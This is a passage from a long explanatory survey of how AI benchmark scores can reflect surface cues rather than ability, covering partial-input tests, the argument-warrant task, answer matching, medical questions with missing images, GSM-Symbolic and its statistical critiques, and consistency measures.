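But the improvement didn't always extend to kinds of sentence the researchers had left out of the new training data. In one trial, the added examples included passive premises only where the hypothesis didn't follow. BERT then failed every item in which the hypothesis did follow from a passive premise. It had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "no" whenever the premise was passive.

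### An argument test, before and after balancing

In another case, a system lost almost all of its score when researchers removed the cues. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task contains a claim and a reason for it. The system must choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects the reason to the claim. One claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

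*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reported that several of the simple systems it tested did no better than guessing, and concluded that the problem "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". BERT later reached 77% in its best run, only three points below people with no training in the task.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced this score to cues in the warrants. The strongest cue was "not". In 64% of items only one warrant contained it, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Choosing it where possible and guessing elsewhere would give

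0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

The "not" cue adds about seven points over the whole collection but less than two on the test items, where the warrant with "not" was right only 52% of the time. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two warrants, BERT still reached 71%, so it must have combined this cue with many weaker ones.

They attribute the remaining six points to further cues, because restoring only the reason added four points to the best score and restoring only the claim added two. This calculation is shaky because it compares only the best of many runs, and the median score fell when they restored either part.

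Their second experiment is much more convincing. They added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that the other warrant became the right one. For the claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every pair of warrants then appears twice with opposite answers, as in a Winograd schema, so any rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced test and never exceeded 53%.

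Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which is a fair description of what it learned from this collection's 1,210 training items. BERT's apparent ability to judge arguments disappeared, whereas the inference systems that Gururangan and colleagues tested kept a good part of their ability on the hard items.

### A warning, not a verdict

These two outcomes show why a high partial-input score doesn't show how a system answers the whole question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only half of each example has to use the giveaways, but a person who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

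They tested this by changing the premise instead of removing it. They took items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The right label was contradiction when the original premise put her in a green field, and it became entailment when the new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara.

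A RoBERTa model that saw both sentences got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, while a word-counting model got 16%. RoBERTa could therefore usually override the cues. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was right only 42% of the time when a hypothesis written as neutral became an entailment.

They recommend treating a high partial-input score as a warning that a system might be ignoring part of the question. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the full input may still rely on cues from only part of it, depending on the task and the data, so researchers have to check each case.

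A low partial-input score can mislead too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a collection in which each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis another. Together the two words give away the label:

| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
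| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A partial-input test would not detect the flaw, but a system could get a perfect score by looking up both code words in the table, without reading the rest of either sentence.

Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden patterns of this kind in SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the items it had been missing. For example, adding "camera" to "The young boy is crying" changed the model's answer to contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

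Designers who use weak models to filter out easy items, as WinoGrande's did, face the same problem, because the filter removes only the patterns that those models can find. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice test that BERT solved easily even though its designers had filtered it this way.

### Choosing from the options alone

Today's language models can take a partial-input test without special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the options from multiple-choice questions without the questions, along with a few solved examples of the same kind. They used three tests: ARC's Challenge Set, the exam questions of MMLU, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common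 answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the right answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so their styles may differ.

Balepur and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Memory.** They gave the models the questions with blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could answer. The models did hardly any better than always choosing the commonest letter. This makes exact memorization an unlikely explanation, though a model could have remembered the answers in another order.
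- **Cues in single options.** They showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all four together, so the models were also comparing the options. If three are odd numbers and one is even, for instance, the even one stands out.
- **Guessing the question.** They told the models to make up a question that would fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing from the options directly. In a sample of 43 cases where LLaMA-2 made up an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

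The last result makes it harder to call the models' success cheating, because working out the missing question from four options takes some knowledge of the subject, unlike noticing which option is longest. But this inference explains only part of their success, so surface cues may well account for some of the rest.

*BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flawed questions, reports that models did much better on questions that they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on questions that the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts than on others. One possible reason is that many questions that models can answer from the options alone are simply easy.

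*From Small to Large* (2026) reports tests of twelve current models on four medical benchmarks. Given only the answer options, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions. Models that did well on the ordinary test also tended to reconstruct more questions, though easier questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

### Free answers in place of options

Models score much higher when they are trained to use cues in the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on options without their questions and then tested it on new items.

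| Test | Guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Two of these tests were attempts to improve on others. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, but a language model wrote the extra wrong options, which apparently made the right answers easier to spot. GoldenSwag consists of HellaSwag items chosen partly because models had trouble answering them without the question, but the trained model did even better on it than on HellaSwag.

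Chandak and colleagues treat such scores as a minimum for the share of items that a system can solve without the question. But the scores overestimate that share, because some guesses are right by chance. If a model can solve a share *s* of the items without the question and guesses the rest, its expected score on MMLU-Pro is *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). A score of 41% makes *s* about 34%, still about a third of the test. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model given the whole question may not use these cues.

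Their solution is to remove the options. The model writes an answer to the question alone, and a second model compares this with the right answer. They call this *answer matching*. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they measured how well several ways of marking agreed with an exact check of the answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect:

| Way of marking | Agreement |
|---|---|
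| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| A large model judges the answer without seeing the right one | 0.72 |
| A small model compares the answer with the right one | 0.97 |

Most errors with multiple choice came from crediting models that couldn't produce the answer themselves. For questions in other subjects, answer matching agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Answer matching also changed the ranking of models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested reached only 60%.

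Not all of this drop reflects shortcuts, because the options also have a legitimate use. Someone who works out an answer and doesn't find it among them knows to try again. But a doctor or an engineer seldom has four options to check against, so the lower score is often the more relevant one. In *From Small to Large*, removing the options widened the gap between smaller models and their larger counterparts from 10.1 points to 13.4.

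Answer matching has limits too. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, many of which made sense only with their options or had several right answers. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers. The method also doesn't remove any cues in the question.

### Medical images that nobody supplied

Medical questions often come with a scan or a photograph, so researchers can test a model by leaving the image out. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with questions from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*.

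| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

These questions also describe the patient, and a good doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from the description, so a high score without the image is not necessarily suspicious. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, which is the appropriate response when the image is missing.

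The wrong options were part of the explanation. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the images fell to 20%. Its score with the images rose to 90.9%, because the new wrong options were easy to rule out. Without an image, GPT-5 had evidently been relying on how the original options related to each other, or on having seen them before.

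*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six collections of questions about images and videos, and to models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This figure overstates how much the models could answer without the images, because it includes correct guesses. For example, a model that scores 80% with images on a four-option test would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

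The models often described the missing image in detail. In a separate test with no instructions beyond the question, they did this more than 60% of the time without mentioning its absence. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its score fell markedly. A partial-input test that asks for a guess can therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the text.

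Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large collection about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result discredits the test, because a model can score well on it without seeing an X-ray. It doesn't show that the leading models used the same patterns in the text, and they scored lower than the model that had only those patterns to use.

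A model's score may fall only a little without the image, either because the model can answer most of the questions from the text or because it can answer few of them even with the image. *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese licensing questions for medical professions, contains examples of both. On its many questions with radiology images, commercial models averaged 77.3% with the images and 68.1% without. On questions about chemical structures, models specialized for medicine averaged only 25.8% with the images and 18.8% without.

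Careful design can reduce the problem. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test about brain scans, has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, spreads the correct options evenly across the answer positions, and excludes question types in which one answer dominated. The best score without the scans was still 49.4%, about ten points above chance, though this was the smallest such gap among the tests compared. On a sample of 100 questions, clinicians with the scans averaged 48.9%.

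Changing an image is more informative than removing it, just as Srikanth and Rudinger learned more by rewriting the premise. For 40 of the *NEJM* questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a distractor correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-5 had learned to associate particular images with answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the images, because a model that ignored them would have kept its old answers and got almost everything wrong.

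*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) tested a smaller change, erasing only the diseased area from each image. When the question named a specific finding, nine models still reported it in 38% to 54% of the edited images.

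## Language models and reworded arithmetic problems

By 2021, neural networks were solving the same kind of problem as STUDENT, with rules they had learned from examples. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) gave them a partial-input test by taking problems for fourth grade or below and deleting the sentence that asks the question. The table shows the scores of the best of three solvers on two standard collections.

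| Collection | Whole problem | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS (2,373 problems) | 88.7% | 77.7% |
| ASDiv-A (1,218 problems) | 82.2% | 64.4% |

Always using the most common type of calculation would score only about 20%. The solvers were trained on complete problems, so their training never required them to answer without the question.

Some of this success is legitimate. If Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 away, the question is probably how many he has left, and a person could guess that too. But Patel and colleagues also built a network that ignored word order, and it still scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. It often relied on a single word. When John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, the network responded to "every" by multiplying, and got 24. Asked how many houses he visits if he delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 in all, it multiplied again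 instead of dividing, and got 72.

### SVAMP

To test for such shortcuts, Patel and colleagues took 100 problems from ASDiv-A and wrote 1,000 variations on them by hand. They called this challenge set SVAMP. In one family of problems, Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5:

| What happens | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jack gives Mary 3 pens | How many does Jack have now? | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Jack gives Mary 3 pens | How many does Mary have now? | 5 + 3 = 8 |
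| Mary gives Jack 3 pens | How many does Jack have now? | 8 + 3 = 11 |

The best solver scored 43.8% on SVAMP. It solved 78.3% of the problems with two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three, where it had to select which numbers to use. As with HANS, the low scores were partly due to the training data. Training the solvers on some of the SVAMP problems as well raised the best score on the rest to about 65%.

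### GSM-Symbolic

Large language models soon replaced these solvers, and GSM8K, a collection of over 8,000 grade-school problems, became a popular test for the new models. By 2024 the best models scored about 95%. But the problems had been online for years, so they might have been in the models' training data.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates. One problem is to find the number of bouncy balls in a collection of 62 toys that also contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. Its template replaces the names and numbers with slots and adds conditions to keep the answer a whole number. A program filled each template's slots in 50 different ways, producing 5,000 problems.

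They also made problems longer or shorter. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute telephone call:

| Version | Pricing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| Standard | As above, but $0.50 a minute after the first 10 minutes | $31 |
| One clause added | As above, but $0.30 a minute after the first 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses added | As above, with 25% off any bill over $10 | $18 |

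The last kind of change adds a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. These are some of the results:

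| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |

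New names and numbers hardly changed GPT-4o's score but lowered Phi-2's by almost 12 points. The irrelevant remarks lowered the scores of every model, even o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Giving the models eight worked examples of the same problem without the remark generally didn't help, though a few improved a lot.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduced steps from their training data. The weaker models were more brittle than STUDENT in one respect, because once STUDENT had the right equations, it solved them equally well whatever the numbers were.

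### Chance and larger numbers

The first objections were statistical. Mirzadeh and colleagues had been struck by how much a model's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems. For a model called Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, showed that chance alone would produce this much variation. If a model gets each problem right with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

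√(100 × *p* × (1 − *p*))

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With 50 sets, the expected gap between the best and the worst would be about 17 points, slightly more than Mirzadeh and colleagues found.

There were only 100 original problems, so chance also affects the comparison with them. Ivanova and colleagues found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers. As a group, the models tended to do worse, but the evidence for this was weak.

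Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school problem will solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so there should be almost no variation. They didn't test this on people, but they found that the model Gemma2-9b sometimes failed a renamed version of a problem it had already solved. New names can't make the arithmetic harder, so these failures are some evidence of brittleness, but people also make careless mistakes.

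New numbers can make the arithmetic harder. In the toy template, the total is at least 100 and there are at least 85 bouncy balls, so the template can't reproduce the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of various sizes. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points across all the templates. For Llama3-8b, the difference was less than one point.

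Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the models rarely get such calculations wrong. For example, 98.9% of Gemma2-9b's calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But on a problem with four calculations, these rates imply at least one mistake 4.3% of the time on GSM8K and 6.6% on the new versions. That difference of about two percentage points matters because the drop in dispute is often only about five. A difference that small can't explain why Phi-3-mini fell from 85% to 37.5% when the problems had two more clauses, though longer problems are harder for people too.

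Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. They confirmed that the new versions contained larger numbers. The drop was statistically significant for 8 models, but for 4 of those it was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers.

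The 8 models seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short computer program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems to compare against. All 20 models were small, and they were out of date by 2026. But these results undermine the general claim that language models in 2024 did worse whenever the names and numbers changed.

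### Remarks that might be relevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse when the problems included the irrelevant remarks, an effect that neither chance nor arithmetic can explain. They called this the most interesting result in the original study.

The main objection is that the remarks may be relevant, because people expect the details in a school problem to be there for a reason. If a problem mentions that five kiwis were unusually small, a pupil might wonder whether Oliver is supposed to throw them away.

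This defence works better for some problems than for others. In one, Liam buys school supplies costing $291 in total. The question is how much he should pay *now*, and the problem includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. O1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is hard to see as a reasonable interpretation because the question is clearly about current prices.

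Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release their altered problems, so nobody else could check how many were ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote remarks for 945 problems, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each remark was irrelevant and accepted only 117.

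One accepted remark is that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. One rejected remark is that officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and decided they were worth two points instead of three, which could change the player's total.

With all 945 remarks, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. With the 117 accepted remarks, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, not a statistically significant change. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the original drop came from models sensibly using information that might have mattered.

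The result for GPT-4o is particularly informative, because this is the same model that had lost about 32 points in 2024. It suggests that ambiguous remarks caused much of the original drop. But there are reasons to be cautious:

- A language model chose which remarks to keep, so it may have kept the ones that language models find easy to ignore. A second model kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed, though the drop was still indistinguishable from zero with the second model's selection.
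- With 117 problems, a real drop of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.
- The original remarks might have been less ambiguous than the new ones.

The most direct check would be to give the remarks to schoolchildren and count how many subtract the small kiwis. Neither study did this.

For leading models, the original effect has mostly disappeared on grade-school problems. New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o even in 2024, and by 2026 adding a clearly irrelevant remark lowered the tested models' scores by at most a couple of points. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that the model it tested did grade-school arithmetic reliably by reasoning step by step. Having the model write a program made it less robust to new names and numbers. This method has the same weakness as STUDENT, because if the model misreads the problem, the computer carries out the wrong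 calculation.

Harder problems and more drastic changes can still greatly reduce accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports a test that altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Models with freely downloadable weights also did much worse, mainly when the test distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually. All the models remained fairly accurate when it only substituted words.

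*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of competition problems on which leading models lost accuracy after changes such as new names, typing errors or irrelevant information. These examples show that such failures still happen, but not how common they are.

### Problems without an answer

Paige and Simon's board problem, which gives a length of −12 feet, tests whether a solver notices that a problem makes no sense. Training may discourage reasoning models from noticing, because developers often reward them for reaching a final answer that a program can check, so nearly every training problem has such an answer.

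*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) argues that this kind of training is incomplete. If a problem leaves out something essential, a good response is to ask for it, give an answer that depends on it, or decline to answer. STUDENT asked for the missing information in the problem about the ship's cargo. The paper describes how to teach all three responses with 120,000 problems that have missing premises, and introduces a test of 274 such problems that people have checked.

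A model may point out in its reasoning that a problem lacks necessary information and then give a number anyway. A pupil does something similar when he sees that a board can't have a negative length but writes down −12 because the exercise asks for a number. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures detecting the gap and declining to answer separately. Suppose a model receives 100 problems with missing information, detects the gap in 80 of them and declines to answer 40 of those 80. Its detection rate is 80%, but its rate of declining after detection is only 50%.

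More reasoning does not necessarily solve this problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models became better at declining underspecified tasks when training rewarded efficient reasoning.

Models tested in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) are told not to invent an answer if a problem has a false premise, an impossible scenario or missing information. This is a fair test of whether a model can recognize such problems when it is looking for them, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do if an impossible problem appeared without warning among ordinary ones.

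### Humanity's First Exam

A model that usually solves a problem may still fail on another try or with slightly different wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave every question six times to each of 18 models.

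They report several kinds of score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five of its six tries. Its single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. To measure consistency, they calculate the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct. If *c* of the six tries were correct, this is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With five correct tries it is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies this figure for all four questions in a family, so it measures how often a model would get all 16 tries right.

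| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at each of four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models on the strictest score average 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked twelfth, is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind on the strictest score. The larger gap is a better guide to choosing a model for a job with many easy steps, where one mistake ruins the result.

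The additional scores also show how a model's errors are distributed. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only 61% of the time. The best models do much better than that because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score hardly changes between one try and four, so when it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong every time. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model fails repeatedly on a few questions or slips occasionally on all of them. The difference matters to someone relying on the model, because asking again helps only with occasional slips.

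Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of underlying ability rarely explains leading models' failures, because the models solve at least one question in nearly every family. This is too generous. The four questions in a family are not always equally hard for models, so solving some of them doesn't show that a model could solve the rest. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, while the other three questions together accounted for only 11.

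The scores also don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the questions were not selected to be hard for those models.

Four people tried the original question in each family, without calculators or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. This is below the best models' single-try scores, even though a question stayed in the test only if at least three of the four people solved it. They were not asked to answer repeatedly or to try the variants, but if their errors fell at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. A low score on the strictest measure therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is more brittle than a person.

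People and models differed more clearly in the kinds of question they got wrong. Before the weaker questions were removed, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. Models did best on mathematics and rule-following and worst on vision. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strictest score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

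Another 8% of the wrong answers resemble the failures that the reworded arithmetic problems were meant to detect. In these cases, a model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was given, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle with its key condition changed. People can also accept false premises. One early question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

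## What the cases share and what a test score can show

The table below compares nine systems that got at least some of their answers from surface cues. The third column shows whether a programmer wrote the rule for using the cue or the system learned it from data. The last column shows what the system could still do after someone changed or removed the cue.

| System and test | Surface cue | Source of the rule | What exposed it | What the system could still do |
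|---|---|---|---|---|
| STUDENT, algebra problems | "Is" for equality, "times" for multiplication | Programmer | Ordinary phrases that look like algebra | Solve the equations, if they were right |
| ELIZA, conversation | Keywords in the user's remarks | Programmer | Interrogators comparing it with a person | Pass for human in 23% of five-minute games |
| Perl program, IQ tests | Keywords that mark the type of question | Programmer | Tests with other types of question | Continue number series it had never seen |
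| Word association, science exam | Words that often occur together | Counts from text | Distractors associated with the question | Get 49% right, against 25% for guessing |
| Combined language models, Winograd sentences | The two candidates | Training data | Swapping the candidates | Solve both versions 31% of the time, against 25% for guessing |
| BERT, natural language inference | Words that both sentences share | Training data | Sentence pairs with shared words but no entailment | Learn to handle most such pairs from extra examples |
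| BERT, choosing warrants | "Not" and other words in the warrants | Training data | A reversed copy of every item | Nothing better than guessing |
| GPT-5, medical images | Relations between the options | Training data | Removing the image and replacing the distractors | Get 91% right with the image and unrelated distractors |
| GPT-4o, school arithmetic | Numbers that look as if they matter | Training data | Remarks meant to be irrelevant | Solve 95% with new names and numbers |

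The GPT-4o row is the most doubtful, because many of the added remarks could reasonably have changed the answer.

The cues usually came from the habits of the people who wrote the text. When a neural network had learned its rule from data, researchers had to find the rule by experiment, as Pfungst did with Hans.

The last column ranges from nothing to 95%, so finding a cue doesn't show how much a system can do without it. Researchers have to measure that separately.

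### From a score to an ability

People who treat a high score as evidence of an ability usually rely on three premises:

1. The system scored high on the test.
2. In people, high scores on this test go with the ability.
3. The same link between score and ability holds for this system.

The first premise is doubtful if a person did part of the work. Bobrow paraphrased problems for STUDENT, and someone wrote out half of Evans's published examples by hand, so those results are partly the work of people. The second premise is true only on average, because some people complete algebra exercises without picturing what the words describe.

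In most of the cases, though, the link fails, and in different ways. The Perl program could continue number series but, unlike most people who can do that, it couldn't follow directions. Aristo couldn't do simple counting but did well on a science exam, which had no reason to test it.

A program can lack abilities that normally go with its score even if it never uses surface cues. MYCIN, for example, used real medical knowledge, yet its advice on cholera left out the fluids that any specialist would think of.

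The same score can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a program. How strong it is depends on how often a test-taker *without* the ability would score high:

odds of ability after the test = odds before × P(high score | ability) / P(high score | no ability)

To use invented numbers, suppose a test-taker has a 50% chance of being able to judge arguments, and 90% of those who can will score high. If only 5% of people who can't judge arguments score high, a high score raises the probability that the test-taker can from 50% to about 95%. Now suppose that 60% of programs without the ability score high because they have learned the cues. A high score then raises the probability only to 60%. If a designer adds a reversed copy of every item, programs that look only at the warrants can't get more than half the answers right, so a high score becomes good evidence again.

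Another approach is to compare several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. Scores on tests of the same ability, such as the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath, should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*). They should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*).

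These checks are useful, but tests that share a cue will also give similar results. The Perl program did well on eight IQ tests by the same psychologist but much worse on tests from other sources, so the eight good results are not eight independent confirmations.

### Failing a test without lacking the ability

A single failure also does not show that a system lacks an ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from psychology and linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A system may know something but fail to show it because of a superficial constraint. Firestone, who concentrates on image classification, calls a comparison "species-fair" if it puts people and machines under equivalent constraints.

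When researchers gave OpenAI's o3 visual puzzles, its score on rotating real objects more than doubled once it could run code to manipulate the pictures. The score without code greatly understates how well the model could work out the answer once it had seen the pictures clearly.

Whether a constraint is superficial depends on the claim. One could object that a rotation puzzle tests whether you can turn a picture in your head, so using software to turn it is cheating. The lower figure is better for comparing o3 with a person who has no tools, but the higher one is right for judging whether o3 can solve such puzzles with ordinary tools.

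A system's defenders can also use the distinction as an excuse, blaming any failure on performance. A reasonable rule is that they name the constraint, remove it and see whether the score rises. The pattern of mistakes also helps identify the cause. Blurred vision or careless reading tends to push a score on two-choice questions towards 50%. A score far below that, like BERT's on the items where the word-overlap rule failed, points to a wrong rule.

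Critics can also be too generous to people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias it calls "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. It argues that critics examine a machine's performance sceptically but rarely do the same for the human performance they compare it with. For example, neither study gave schoolchildren the arithmetic problems about undersized kiwis. When researchers do test people, they sometimes score lower than expected. Online workers averaged only 76% on the inference items that BERT failed.

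### What the remedies cost

Most of the remedies for shortcuts make it harder to score high without the ability, and all of them cost something.

Rewording can change how hard a question is. The new versions of the grade-school problems often had larger numbers, and some of the added remarks were ambiguous. Designers can check for this by giving both versions to people, which takes time and money but is usually worth doing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend deliberately including variations, because examinations for people hardly ever repeat a question in different words, while language models are sensitive to small changes. They also point out that the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. A model's score on them is a poor guide to how it would do with inconvenient ones.

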